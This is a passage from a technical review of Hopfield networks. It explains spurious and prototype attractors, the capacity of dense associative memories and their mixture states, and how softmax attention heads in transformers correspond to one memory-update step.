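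They found similar stages in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They started the network from a stored picture of an ankle boot and varied the steepness of the energy function. At high steepness, the network stayed on the picture. As they lowered the steepness, the network settled on a generic boot, then on a generic shoe, and finally on a blank image common to the whole collection. The test used a single starting picture, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't check its numerical predictions.

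### Learning features from examples

In the prototype experiments, every example is a damaged version of one template. In *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2026) instead use examples that share parts. They draw D random patterns, called features. To make an example, they add all the features with random weights and take the sign of the total at each neuron. The network stores P such examples with the ordinary Hebb rule and is never trained on a feature by itself. With 60 features, an example's overlap with any one of them is typically only about 0.1.

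The number of examples per neuron, P/N, and the number of features per neuron, D/N, determine how the network behaves. If D/N is small and fixed, adding examples takes the network through three phases.

- In the storage phase, the examples are attractors. They interfere with one another more than random patterns would, so this phase ends below 0.138 examples per neuron.
- In the spin-glass phase, neither the examples nor the features are attractors.
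- In the learning phase, the features are attractors.

The learning phase exists because the random weights average out over many examples. The connection between two neurons then depends only on how many features give them the same value, and it is proportional to the one Hebb's rule would have produced from the features. The features therefore act as stored patterns and have the same limit of 0.138 per neuron. Storing that many features would take infinitely many examples, but a finite number is enough for fewer features.

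To check the theory, Negri and colleagues started simulated networks exactly at a feature, let them settle, and measured how much the final state overlapped with that feature. At 0.03 features per neuron, the overlap jumped from near zero to a high value as the number of examples increased, closely matching the calculation. In the tests on examples, they used networks of 2,000 neurons and averaged 25 runs at each setting. The storage phase extended slightly further than predicted, but the difference shrank in larger networks.

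### Attractors at examples the network never saw

Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, found a further phase. They built each training example from a few features, such as three, with random signs. They made test examples the same way from the same features but left them out of training. They then started networks of 32,000 neurons from a feature, a training example or a test example and measured how much of that pattern remained once the network had settled, averaging over 40 runs.

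With few training examples, the network preserved them almost perfectly. As the number grew, it lost the examples and then acquired the features. With still more, the overlap for training examples rose to nearly 1 again and the overlap for test examples rose with it, so the network had become stable at patterns it had never stored.

Storing more examples could hardly have freed up room in a network that was already full. Kalaj and colleagues explain the recovery by the mixtures of the original Hopfield theory. Once the features act as stored patterns, an example built from the majority of three features is an ordinary three-pattern mixture, whether or not it was in the training set. Such mixtures are stable if there are few enough features. With 320 features, there are about 43 million such examples, so the network can have far more attractors than training examples.

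The explanation also predicts that, with unlimited training examples, three-feature mixtures are stable up to about 0.03 features per neuron, the same load as for three-pattern mixtures in the original network. Examples built from five or seven features should need fewer features per neuron or more training data to be stable. The simulations showed this ordering, and the calculated transition points agreed well with the measured ones. Kalaj and colleagues discovered the effect in simulations before explaining it, but the agreement is still good evidence for the explanation. The calculation assumed that training examples combine all the features, while the simulated ones combined only a few, and the researchers call the agreement unexpected.

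In the storage phase, a pattern that stays unchanged when presented to the network is evidence of memorization, because stability suggests that the pattern was in the training set. In the later phase, new examples are also stable, so stability shows only that a pattern fits the features.

The experiments started from features that the researchers already knew, so they show that these features are resting states but not that anyone could discover them. Kalaj and colleagues note that in the learning phase, a random start leads to a spin-glass state with high probability, and that nobody knows how to find the features without some prior information about them. Random probing could therefore miss the attractors that matter most.

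### Telling prototypes from other spurious states

If some spurious states are useful and others are not, it would help to tell them apart without knowing what the network has stored. Robins and McCallum (2004), in *A robust method for distinguishing between learned and spurious attractors*, proposed doing this from the energies of the individual neurons. The energy of neuron i in a state s is

Eᵢ = −½ sᵢhᵢ,

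where hᵢ is its local field. This is minus half the stability margin, so it is negative when the neuron is stable. The energy profile is the list of these energies sorted from lowest to highest. Sorting discards which neuron is which, and this makes it possible to compare profiles from different networks.

The stability ratio reduces the profile to a single number, the total energy of the most stable tenth of the neurons divided by that of the least stable tenth. The 2004 paper defines energy with the opposite sign, which inverts the ratio. When there is almost no cross-talk, every neuron in a stored pattern has the same margin, so the ratio is 1. In a three-pattern mixture, the margins are 3/2 at a quarter of the neurons and 1/2 at the rest, so the ratio is 3. In a five-pattern mixture, it is 4.25.

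A prototype is also a mixture, but its profile is much flatter because its patterns mostly agree. With 100 copies and a noise rate of 0.2, about 80 copies match the template at a typical neuron, and the number is usually close to 80 at the others, so the copies give every neuron a margin of about 36, give or take 5. In the 2024 experiments near the prototype capacity, the other spurious states had a "core" of very stable neurons and many others that were barely stable, whereas the neurons in the prototypes were all about equally stable.

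McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025), in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, tested whether the full profile works better than the ratio. Their standard network had 256 neurons and stored 100 noisy copies of each of 20 templates, with a noise rate of 0.2. The resulting 2,000 patterns are more than 50 times the number of random patterns such a network can hold, but there are only 0.078 templates per neuron. They started each network from 10,000 random states and labeled an end state spurious if it was neither a template nor a copy. They then trained classifiers on labeled profiles from 10 networks and tested them on 100 others.

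The classifiers were small neural networks, support vector machines (which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the examples of each), and a simple statistical model whose only input was the stability ratio. McAlister and colleagues scored them with macro F1, which combines the share of each class that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right, and gives every class equal weight.

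No classifier won every comparison, but those that used the whole profile generally did better than the stability ratio. A neural network with a single layer scored within about 0.01 of the deepest one. Most designs needed very little data and did as well with profiles from one training network as from 25. Transfer to networks trained under other conditions was less consistent:

| Difference between networks | Result |
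|---|---|
| 10 or 20 templates | Classifiers trained on 10 did markedly worse on 20; the reverse generally worked |
| Noise of 0.1 or 0.2 | Good transfer in both directions |
| Training at noise 0.3, testing at lower noise | Poor transfer, except for the stability ratio |
| 50 or 100 copies per template | Good transfer |
| Training on 10 copies, testing on 50 or 100 | Poor transfer |
| Networks storing unrelated patterns | Frequent confusion of stored patterns with prototypes |

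Most of the failures occur because a classifier trained on networks with unstable templates can recognize a template by its few neurons with positive energy, which stable templates don't have. Templates are usually unstable at a noise rate of 0.3 or with only 10 copies.

The result for 10 copies also exposes a weakness in the 2024 theory. For 20 templates with 10 copies each, its error formula gives a chance of about 1 in 40,000 that a given neuron in a template is unstable. Nearly all templates should therefore be stable, but far fewer were in the 2025 experiments. The formula treats all examples from outside the template's group as random and independent, but copies of another template tend to push a neuron in the same direction. These pushes add up, more than doubling the variance of the cross-talk at 10 copies per template and multiplying it by about 14 at 100.

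A classifier can also be accurate on each class and still produce many false alarms. In one typical test, a classifier correctly labeled 95.6% of the prototypes, 74.1% of the stored copies and 99.2% of the other spurious states. But prototypes were so rare that only 3.4% of the states it called prototypes were correctly labeled. Most of the false alarms were stored copies, which are unstable in these networks, so checking whether any neuron would flip could exclude them. Even then, only about 44% of the remaining states it called prototypes would be correctly labeled.

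The confusion between stored patterns and prototypes in the last row of the table is harder to fix. Unrelated stored patterns have flat profiles when there are few enough of them to be stable, but prototypes have flat profiles too. A flat profile shows that the network's connections support a state consistently, but that support can come from one stored pattern or from a hundred similar ones. A state and its inverse also have the same profile, because reversing every neuron reverses every local field and leaves all the energies unchanged.

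This method requires the network's weights and an energy that can be calculated separately for each neuron. Training the classifier also requires labeled states from networks with known patterns. The network under investigation can have unknown patterns, but its load and noise must be similar to those of the training networks. An investigator who does not know what the network has stored may not know its load or noise either. A transformer's developers have its weights, but ordinary transformers have no established equivalent of per-neuron energy.

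## Dense associative memories: greater capacity and the mixtures that remain

A classical Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons can hold about 138 random patterns, which is too few for most practical uses. It can hold many more if its energy function makes one close match count for more than several weak ones. Researchers call these networks dense associative memories, or modern Hopfield networks. But greater capacity does not by itself remove spurious states. Whether mixtures survive depends on how steep the energy is, how full the network is and how similar the stored patterns are.

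### A steeper energy function

For each stored pattern, let x_μ = Σᵢ ξᵢ^μ sᵢ, which is N times the overlap. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, defined the energy as

E = −Σ_μ F(x_μ),

where the designer chooses the function F. Apart from a constant factor, F(x) = x² gives the original network. To update a neuron, one computes the energy for both of its values and keeps the value with the lower energy.

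Their smallest example has three neurons and four patterns: (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). With F(x) = x², all eight states have an energy of −12, so energy does not distinguish the stored patterns from the other four states, which are their inverses. With F(x) = x³, the stored patterns have an energy of −24 and their inverses have +24, so the network stores more patterns than it has neurons.

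### How capacity grows with the power

For F(x) = xⁿ, the capacity follows from the same contest between signal and noise as in the original network. Suppose the network is exactly in pattern 1 and one neuron flips. The value of x for pattern 1 falls from N to N − 2, which raises the energy by

Nⁿ − (N − 2)ⁿ ≈ 2nNⁿ⁻¹.

This is the signal that holds the neuron in place. For any other random pattern, x is typically about √N in size, and the flip changes that pattern's term by about 2nxⁿ⁻¹, up or down with equal probability. With K patterns, these changes have a total variance of about

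4n² (2n − 3)!! K Nⁿ⁻¹,

where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3 (1, 3 and 15 for n = 2, 3 and 4). Dividing the signal by the standard deviation of the noise gives

√( Nⁿ⁻¹ / ((2n − 3)!! K) ).

As the network grows, K can increase in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹ without changing this ratio. The number of patterns can therefore grow as N² with a cubic energy and as N³ with a quartic energy.

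The constant of proportionality depends on what counts as successful recall. Krotov and Hopfield let each neuron have a 0.5% chance of being unstable, a threshold they call arbitrary. For n = 2 this gives about 0.14N, close to the true limit, even though the estimate ignores the feedback that determines that limit. If a given pattern must have no errors, the capacity is

K ≈ Nⁿ⁻¹ / (2 (2n − 3)!! ln N).

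Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017) proved this second result for a closely related network in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*.

Mimura, Sumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory*, followed recall over repeated updates. In the original network, the variance of the noise changes as recall proceeds. They found that for n ≥ 3 it does not depend on the overlap with the pattern being recalled, so they expect fewer cases in which recall starts well and then fails. If one ignores the lingering influence of earlier states, the overlap m becomes

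erf( mⁿ⁻¹ / √(2a) )

after each update, where a = (2n − 3)!! K/Nⁿ⁻¹. Recall is possible up to a = 0.252 for n = 3 and 0.197 for n = 4, or about 0.084N² and 0.013N³ patterns.

The formula also gives the fraction of flipped neurons that the network can correct. At a load of a = 0.1, recall requires a starting overlap of about 0.42 for n = 3 and 0.68 for n = 4, so the network can tolerate flips in about 29% and 16% of its neurons, respectively. In a network of 1,000 neurons, this load is about 33,000 patterns for n = 3 and 6.7 million for n = 4.

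### Exponential capacity

Demircigil and colleagues also studied F(x) = eˣ. The pattern being recalled contributes about e^N to the sum, while an unrelated pattern typically contributes about e^√N, so it takes exponentially many unrelated patterns to outweigh the recalled one. They proved that if α is below ½ ln 2 (about 0.35), the probability that e^(αN) random patterns are all stable approaches 1 as the network grows. At that limit, the number of patterns is the square root of the number of possible states.

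Repairing damage lowers the limit. If a fraction ρ of the neurons is flipped at random and one update of each neuron must restore the pattern, the proof requires

α < ¼[(1 + y) ln(1 + y) + (1 − y) ln(1 − y)], where y = 1 − 2ρ.

For a network of 100 neurons, the formulas give the following rough capacities:

| Energy | Requirement | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2 | A given pattern has no errors | 11 |
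| n = 3 | A given pattern has no errors | 360 |
| n = 3 | Recall with some errors | 840 |
| n = 4 | A given pattern has no errors | 7,240 |
| n = 4 | Recall with some errors | 13,000 |
| exponential | All patterns are stable | 10¹⁵ |
| exponential | All patterns recover from 10% flips | 10⁸ |
| exponential | All patterns recover from 20% flips | 15,000 |

Capacity also depends on the type of pattern. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (Lucibello and Mézard, 2023) analyzes a version with continuous states, in which a pattern counts as retrieved if the network settles almost exactly on it from a nearby start. If all patterns have the same length and random directions, making the energy steeper raises the capacity without limit, but the basins become very small. If the entries come from a normal distribution, the patterns vary in length, and the network can store at most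 e^(0.5N) of them and still retrieve a typical one. The calculation guarantees retrieval of every pattern only up to about e^(0.17N).

*On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (Vermet, 2026) gives a natural storage scale of (N/ln N)ⁿ for patterns in which few neurons are active, compared with Nⁿ⁻¹ for patterns with equal numbers of both values.

### What becomes of mixtures

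These results show when stored patterns are stable, but not which other states are stable. The majority mixture of three random patterns has an overlap of 1/2 with each of them, so x = N/2 for all three. Its terms add up to 3(N/2)ⁿ, compared with Nⁿ for a stored pattern, so the mixture is 3/2ⁿ times as deep.

To test whether it is stable, flip a neuron at which two of the patterns agree with the mixture and the third does not. Two of the x values fall by 2 and the third rises by 2. In a large network, each change alters the corresponding term by about 2n(N/2)ⁿ⁻¹, so one loss and the gain cancel and the other loss remains. The sum falls, the energy rises, and the neuron stays as it was. At a neuron where all three patterns agree, the flip costs three times as much. With few other patterns and no randomness in the updates, the mixture is therefore a fixed point for every power n, but it becomes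 shallower and easier to disturb:

| Power n | Depth relative to a stored pattern | Smallest cost of a flip, relative to a stored pattern | Flips toward one pattern that destroy the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 8.3% of neurons |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1/4 | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1/8 | 2.9% |

More generally, *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) constructs a class of mixtures that are energy minima and finds that dense models share a set of them. This fits earlier simulations in which spurious states could be carried over from one dense model to another.

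Odd powers remove some spurious states. The inverse of a stored pattern has x = −N, so with an odd power its energy is high and it is no longer an attractor. Mixtures that include an inverted pattern become unstable for the same reason.

Noise from other stored patterns also destroys mixtures. This noise is about the same in a mixture as in a stored pattern, but the mixture's signal is only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ as strong, so a mixture should tolerate about 4ⁿ⁻¹ times fewer patterns. This rough estimate gives a factor of 4 for n = 2 and 256 for n = 5. The calculated limits for n = 2 are 0.138 patterns per neuron for stored patterns and 0.03 for mixtures, which differ by a factor of 4.6.

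This may explain why Krotov and Hopfield saw no spurious end states in one of their tests. They stored 2,000 random patterns in 100 neurons and started the network from 10,000 random states. With n = 2 and n = 3, the network was over capacity and recall failed. With n = 4, most runs recovered a pattern perfectly, and with n ≥ 5, every run ended in a stored pattern. For n = 5, 2,000 patterns are only about a fiftieth of the no-error capacity, but too many for three-pattern mixtures to be stable. The test therefore does not rule out mixtures in a lightly loaded network.

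### Why the exponential energy removes them

With F(x) = eˣ, the three-pattern mixture has a sum of 3e^(N/2). If a neuron flips where two patterns outvote the third, the sum becomes

e^(N/2) (2e⁻² + e²) ≈ 7.7e^(N/2).

The flip more than doubles the sum, which lowers the energy, so the mixture is unstable. Under a power law, a single flip changes each term by a small fraction, and the two losses outweigh the one gain. Under the exponential, the flip multiplies one term by 7.4 and can at most reduce the other two to zero.

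The result depends on the scale b of the exponent in F(x) = e^(bx). The flip lowers the energy only if b is greater than ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. Below that value the mixture is a fixed point, but unless b is very small, a few flips toward one pattern are enough to destroy it (three at b = 0.05).

A high power can also make mixtures unstable in a small network. For 100 neurons and exact overlaps of 1/2, the mixture becomes unstable at n = 19. The claim that mixtures survive every power therefore holds only for networks that are large compared with the power.

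### Noise and the state with no overlap

Randomness in the updates gives networks with n > 2 a spurious state that the original network lacks at temperatures where it can recall patterns. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* analyzes such networks well below capacity. With a single pattern, the quantity that noisy updates lower is the free energy, which combines the energy with the number of states that share a given overlap. Near zero overlap, the free energy per neuron is approximately

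f(m) ≈ −mⁿ + Tm²/2.

The first term pulls the network toward the pattern. The second pushes it back toward zero overlap, because far more states have an overlap near zero than any other value. For n = 2, both terms are proportional to m² near zero, and the first is larger below T = 2. This threshold is T = 1 in the usual units, where the energy has an extra factor of ½. For n > 2, mⁿ is much smaller than m² near zero, so zero overlap is a local minimum at every temperature above zero.

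The neurons keep flipping at random and only the overlap settles, unlike in a spin-glass state. The basin shrinks as the temperature falls and vanishes at T = 0, so it would not appear in an analysis without noise.

For a single pattern, the overlap changes at the rate −m + tanh(nmⁿ⁻¹/T). At T = 1, this equation gives:

| Power n | Wrong neurons after recall | Most flips the network can correct |
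|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1% | just under 50% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 24% |

Networks with higher powers recall a pattern more accurately, but only if they start from a less damaged copy. When recall succeeds, they also tend to settle faster at intermediate temperatures. To correct as much damage as a network with a lower power, they have to run at a lower temperature, where recall dissipates more energy. Driving a network from one memory to another with an external signal also took more work at higher powers, although the researchers compared only one family of signals.

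Networks with three or more memories also have mixture attractors at temperatures above zero. In a large network, a randomly damaged copy of a memory almost never falls into a mixture, because it overlaps substantially with only that memory. A starting state that already resembles several memories can fall into one.

### From features to prototypes

Krotov and Hopfield also trained the memories instead of choosing them. Their network had 2,000 memories, with 784 neurons for the pixels of a handwritten digit and 10 for its class. Training adjusted the memories until a single update of the class neurons gave the right class.

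For n = 2 or 3, individual memories looked like features that several digits share, and most supported three to five classes. At n = 30, most resembled whole digits or large parts of them, and more than 40% supported only one class. For over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other memory contributed less than 90% as much to the decision as the strongest one. A steep energy function favors a single close match, so one memory has to contain the information about a digit.

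These prototypes are memory vectors learned in training, whereas the prototype states of the classical network are attractors that form from many stored examples. McAlister and colleagues point out that they found prototypes at n = 2, where Krotov and Hopfield found only features. The results are compatible because McAlister and colleagues describe the states in which a network settles, while Krotov and Hopfield describe the memories themselves.

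Krotov and Hopfield showed that their one-step classifier is equivalent to an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer, whose activation function is the derivative of F. A transformer's feed-forward layer has a similar form. But the classifier stops after one update, before the network can settle into a stable state, so the equivalence does not show that a feed-forward layer has attractors.

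### Related patterns

Krotov and Hopfield caution that capacity may be different for correlated patterns than for random ones, though they expect it still to grow rapidly with n. The difference can be large. For example, suppose a network of 1,000 neurons stores ten copies of a template, each with a different block of 100 neurons flipped, but not the template itself. Any two copies have an overlap of 0.6, and each copy has an overlap of 0.8 with the template.

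Suppose n = 4 and the network starts in one of the copies. At each neuron in that copy's flipped block, the copy pushes toward the current value with a strength of 1, while the other nine push the other way with a combined strength of 9 × 0.6³, or about 1.9. The neuron flips, and the network moves to the template, which was never stored. The same happens from every copy, so the network loses all ten, even though it could hold nearly five million random patterns without errors.

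From n = 6 upward, the copies are stable, but the template remains an attractor. Up to n = 10, it has lower energy than the copies. Raising the power can therefore restore the stored patterns without removing the spurious state.

The exponential energy easily keeps these ten copies apart, but it can also merge patterns that are close enough. If nine stored patterns each differ from a template at one neuron, a different one for each pattern, the template has the lowest energy and the network moves from each of the nine to the template. Dehghani stresses that exponential capacity depends on the patterns being sufficiently separated.

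Patterns can also interfere because they are associated, even if they do not look alike. In *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model*, Burns (2024) connected patterns in a graph and used an update rule that moves the network toward the best match and its neighbors. When both effects are positive, the network cannot retrieve a connected pattern without also partly retrieving its neighbors. Burns considers that the usual notion of capacity does not apply here and instead examines which pattern has the highest overlap.

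Real examples often resemble one another, so a damaged copy of one may overlap substantially with many others. Capacity theorems for random patterns therefore do not guarantee that a network trained on real data has no spurious states.

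## A single attention head as a memory lookup

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed that one update of a dense associative memory with continuous states does the same calculation as one head. The keys act as the stored patterns.

### From the exponential energy to attention

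The binary network with exponential energy has E = −Σ exp(x_μ), where x_μ is the inner product of the state with pattern μ. Ramsauer and colleagues took the logarithm of the sum and added a quadratic term:

E(s) = −(1/β) ln Σ_μ exp(β ξ^μ·s) + ½ s·s + constant.

The quadratic term stops the state from growing without limit, which cannot happen when every neuron is +1 or −1. The inverse temperature β sets how sharply the memory favors its best match. The slope of this energy is

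∇E(s) = s − Σ_μ p_μ ξ^μ, where p_μ = exp(β ξ^μ·s) / Σ_ν exp(β ξ^ν·s).

The formula for the weights p_μ is the softmax function. It makes them positive and makes them add up to one. The update replaces the state with the weighted average of the patterns:

s → Σ_μ p_μ ξ^μ.

This is a full step down the slope, and it never raises the energy, although such a step could overshoot in general. The logarithmic term is concave, so its tangent at the current state lies on or above it everywhere. Replacing the term with this tangent gives a simple bowl that touches the energy at the current state and is nowhere below it. The weighted average is the bottom of the bowl, so the energy there cannot be higher than at the current state. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeated updates approach stationary points of the energy, which are local minima or saddle points.

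Each step of the update has a counterpart in the head:

| Associative memory | Attention head |
|---|---|
| state s | query |
| stored patterns ξ^μ | keys |
| inner products ξ^μ·s | scores |
| inverse temperature β | 1/√(number of entries in a key) |
| softmax weights p_μ | attention weights |
| weighted average of the patterns | weighted average of the values |

The match in the last row is exact only if the values are the same as the keys. Ramsauer and colleagues allow for other values by multiplying the retrieved average by another matrix. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* that the match also covers only one update. An associative memory would feed the average back in as its next state, but an attention head does not.

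### Three kinds of fixed point

If one did repeat the update, the state could settle at one of three kinds of fixed point. A pattern well separated from all the others has a fixed point close to it. A group of patterns that resemble one another but differ from the rest can share a fixed point near their average, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. If no pattern stands out, the only fixed point is near the average of all the patterns.

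The metastable states of attention are spurious states, much like the prototypes that form from many similar examples. They do not decay, although in physics "metastable" usually describes a state that lasts a long time but eventually decays.

A pattern's separation is the gap between its inner product with itself and its largest inner product with any other pattern. The distance between a pattern and its fixed point shrinks exponentially as β times this gap grows, but it never reaches zero, because softmax gives every pattern some weight. For well-separated patterns, a single update lands very close to the fixed point, which Ramsauer and colleagues stress because a transformer runs each layer only once.

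### When two keys merge

The case of two keys shows how far apart patterns must be. Suppose k₁ and k₂ have the same length and are a distance d apart. After one update, the state lies on the line between them, and its position depends only on the difference between the two weights, t = p₁ − p₂. At t = 1 the state is at k₁, at t = −1 it is at k₂, and at t = 0 it is at the midpoint. The difference between the two scores, multiplied by β, is βd²t/2, so the next update gives

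t → tanh(βd²t/4).

If βd² is 4 or less, the only fixed point is t = 0, and every starting state ends at the midpoint. If βd² is greater than 4, the midpoint becomes unstable and two minima appear, one on each side. The overlap in a noisy Hopfield network with a single pattern obeys the same equation, with 4/(βd²) as the temperature.

For keys with 64 entries, β is 1/√64, or 1/8, so two keys have separate attractors only if d² exceeds 32. The table follows a state that starts exactly at k₁:

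| Squared distance d² | Weight on k₁ after one update | Weight on k₁ after many updates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73% | 50% |
| 32 | 88% | 50% |
| 40 | 92% | 86% |
| 64 | 98% | 98% |

At a squared distance of 32, repeated updates would erase the difference between the keys, but a single update still gives k₁ seven times as much weight as k₂. A real query can also have a much larger norm than the keys, which increases the difference between the scores and lets the head put almost all its weight on one key. The head may therefore easily distinguish two keys that share an attractor.

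Ramsauer and colleagues also rewrite the energy as the negative logarithm of a sum of bell curves, one centered on each key, each with variance 1/β. This form explains the threshold, because two equal bell curves have separate peaks only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart, which again gives βd² > 4. If the keys differ in length, the longer key has a taller curve, and the shorter key's curve may not form a separate peak.

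*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (Alswaidan and Varner, 2026) shows that, for any number of keys, the energy has a single minimum if βσ² < 2. Here σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of keys, which measures how far the keys jointly extend in any one direction. For two opposite keys, the condition reduces to βd² < 4. If the keys share a large common component, σ can be large even when they are close together, so βσ² > 2 does not prove that there are several minima.

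Whether two keys merge depends strongly on their length. At β = 1/8, two keys of length 1 always merge, because they are at most 2 apart. Two keys of length 8 merge only if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.75.

Whether a key has its own attractor also depends on the number of other keys. Suppose a key of length 8 is stored with 200 others that are at right angles to it and average to zero. Starting from the first key, one update gives that key 94% of the weight. The next three updates give it 90%, 87% and 84%, and the decline then speeds up until the state reaches the average of all the keys. With more than about 160 such other keys, the first key has no attractor of its own, although one pass of attention would retrieve it almost perfectly.

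### Sorting trained heads by how widely they average

Ramsauer and colleagues used the three kinds of fixed point to classify heads in BERT, a language model whose attention covers the words on both sides of each position. For each head, they counted the smallest number of attention weights that add up to 90%, and took the median over many sequences. In the standard BERT model, with sequences of 512 tokens, they found this pattern:

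| Tokens that share 90% of the weight | Where such heads were common |
|---|---|
| more than 256 | first layer |
| 65 to 256 | layers 3 to 5 |
| 16 or fewer | layers 6 to 8 |
| 17 to 64 | last layers |

They suggested that the heads in the last layers collect the information needed for the task, and that the very broad heads in the first layer hardly depend on their input. They proposed replacing the broad heads with fixed averages over nearby positions, which need about a hundredth as many parameters.

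Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT model and tracked its attention heads during training. Many heads in the middle layers switched to narrow attention after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply, and changed little afterward. They left open whether this switch helps the model or is a harmful side effect.

The counts measure how widely a head averages in one pass. They do not show that the head is near a fixed point, because nobody repeated the update to see where it would settle. In the example with 200 extra keys, the count would be 1, suggesting retrieval of a single pattern, even though that pattern has no attractor. The theory also did not predict which layers would average broadly.

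### Sparse weights

Replacing softmax can make averages much rarer. Hu and colleagues used sparsemax, which sets small weights to exactly zero, and proved a tighter bound on the retrieval error. Santos, Niculae and colleagues extended this in *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) to entmax, a family of functions whose parameter α gives softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. For any α above 1, the network can settle exactly on a stored pattern. For patterns of equal length, this requires the pattern's separation from the others to be at least 1/((α − 1)β).

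For sparsemax with two keys of equal length, the condition becomes βd² ≥ 2, so the required squared distance at β = 1/8 falls from 32 to 16. At the sparsemax threshold, the attractors jump directly from the midpoint to the keys, whereas just above the softmax threshold the two attractors are still close to the midpoint.

Santos and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They stored the training images, started the network from test images and counted how many stored images contributed to the final state:

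| Weighting | One image, β = 0.1 | More than ten images, β = 0.1 | One image, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | 3.5% | 85.5% | 97.8% |
| entmax, α = 1.5 | 69.2% | 11.9% | 99.9% |
| sparsemax | 88.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

The choice of function largely determines whether the network averages at β = 0.1, but hardly matters at β = 1. Sparsity does not always favor single patterns. A related function, normmax, tends to spread its weight evenly over the few patterns it keeps, and with α = 5 and β = 0.1 it settled on exactly two images in 31% of cases.

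A network that returns a combination of images, instead of settling on one, has an advantage when the answer depends on several items. In another experiment, a classifier had to decide whether a bag of digits contained at least K nines. With K = 1, softmax was the most accurate method, at 98.4%. With K = 5, its accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 95.1% for a method that retrieves combinations of five patterns.

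### When an average is the right answer

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against treating averages as failed retrievals. The model receives a prompt with many clean vectors from one distribution, followed by another vector from the same distribution with random noise added. It must estimate the clean version of that last vector. Each prompt uses a new distribution, so the model cannot succeed by remembering its training data.

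The best possible estimate follows from probability theory. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and the noisy vector is y. A candidate x then has a posterior probability proportional to its original probability times exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²). The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all candidates, weighted by these probabilities. If all clean vectors have the same length, the squared lengths cancel and only exp(x·y/σ²) remains. Using the clean vectors x₁, …, x_L from the prompt in place of the unknown distribution gives

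estimate = Σ_t x_t exp(x_t·y/σ²) / Σ_t exp(x_t·y/σ²).

This is one pass of softmax attention with β = 1/σ², so the average is broader when the inputs are noisier. Smart and colleagues proved that the formula approaches the best possible estimate as the number of clean vectors grows.

They then trained single attention layers from random weights on three versions of the task, with clean vectors drawn from a random flat subspace, a sphere inside such a subspace, or eight clusters. Each vector had 16 entries, and each prompt contained 500 clean vectors. In all three versions, the trained layer's error was close to the theoretical optimum, and its weight matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, as the theory predicted.

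For flat subspaces, the theory gives an attention layer without softmax, in which the product of the two multiples should be 1/3, and training produced 0.327. A softmax layer did about equally well by using a small β and enlarging its output to compensate. For clusters, the learned β was 5.1, while the formula gives 10 for clusters of zero width. This difference had little effect on the error because both solutions lie in a broad valley of parameter combinations where the loss changes little.

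Further updates can make the estimate worse. Smart and colleagues illustrate this with 20 clean points on a circle of radius 1 and a noise variance of 10, so β is 0.1. No two points can be more than 2 apart, so βd² is at most 0.4, and the energy has only one minimum. Repeated updates would take every noisy input to the same point, losing all the information in the input. A single update moves the estimate toward the clean points but keeps it dependent on the input. Retrieving one of the clean points exactly would also be worse on average than a single update, because the true vector usually isn't one of them.

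This experiment meets the requirement that theory come before measurement, because the formulas predicted the weights that training later produced. But the prediction came from probability theory, and the energy only redescribed the result. Smart and colleagues also chose tasks that a single layer can solve, and squared error favors averages of the possible answers. If a model has to return one of two names, an average of their vectors may correspond to neither. The experiment does show that a broad average can be what a well-trained head should compute, so finding one is not a sign of a fault.

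### Where the equivalence stops

Dehghani accepts the exact match for a single update but warns against extending it to a whole transformer. Several parts of the model break the link to an energy function.

- A head learns its values separately from its keys. The output is then still a weighted average, but generally not a step down the energy.
- Each layer has many heads, and the model adds up their outputs. One head may pull the vector toward one set of patterns while another head pulls it elsewhere.
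- The residual stream adds the result to the old vector instead of replacing it. Normalization then rescales the vector, and a feed-forward layer changes it again.
- Causal masks let influence run only from earlier positions to later ones, which breaks the symmetry that the classical proof of settling needs.
- The stack of layers is finite, and each layer computes new keys as well as having its own weights, so the stored patterns change between one update and the next.

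Smart and colleagues give a precise condition for the first of these problems. The update is a gradient descent step on some energy only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric, which constrains how the key, query and value weights relate. Multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this constraint, but ordinary training does not enforce it. One can always compute the log-sum-exp energy from a head's keys, but the model's own computation is not guaranteed to lower it.

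### Designs that restore an energy

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the Energy Transformer, a modified transformer from 2023 in which the whole block computes steps that lower a single energy function. Its designers built that function in, so its behavior is not evidence that an ordinary transformer has one.

*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the standard design. It gives each position its own energy, which depends on that position and the ones before it, so the causal mask is no longer an obstacle. One descent step on this energy gives ordinary multi-head attention, including the residual addition, if each head uses one matrix for both keys and values and another for both queries and outputs. Sharing two of the three matrices in a feed-forward layer gives a similar result.

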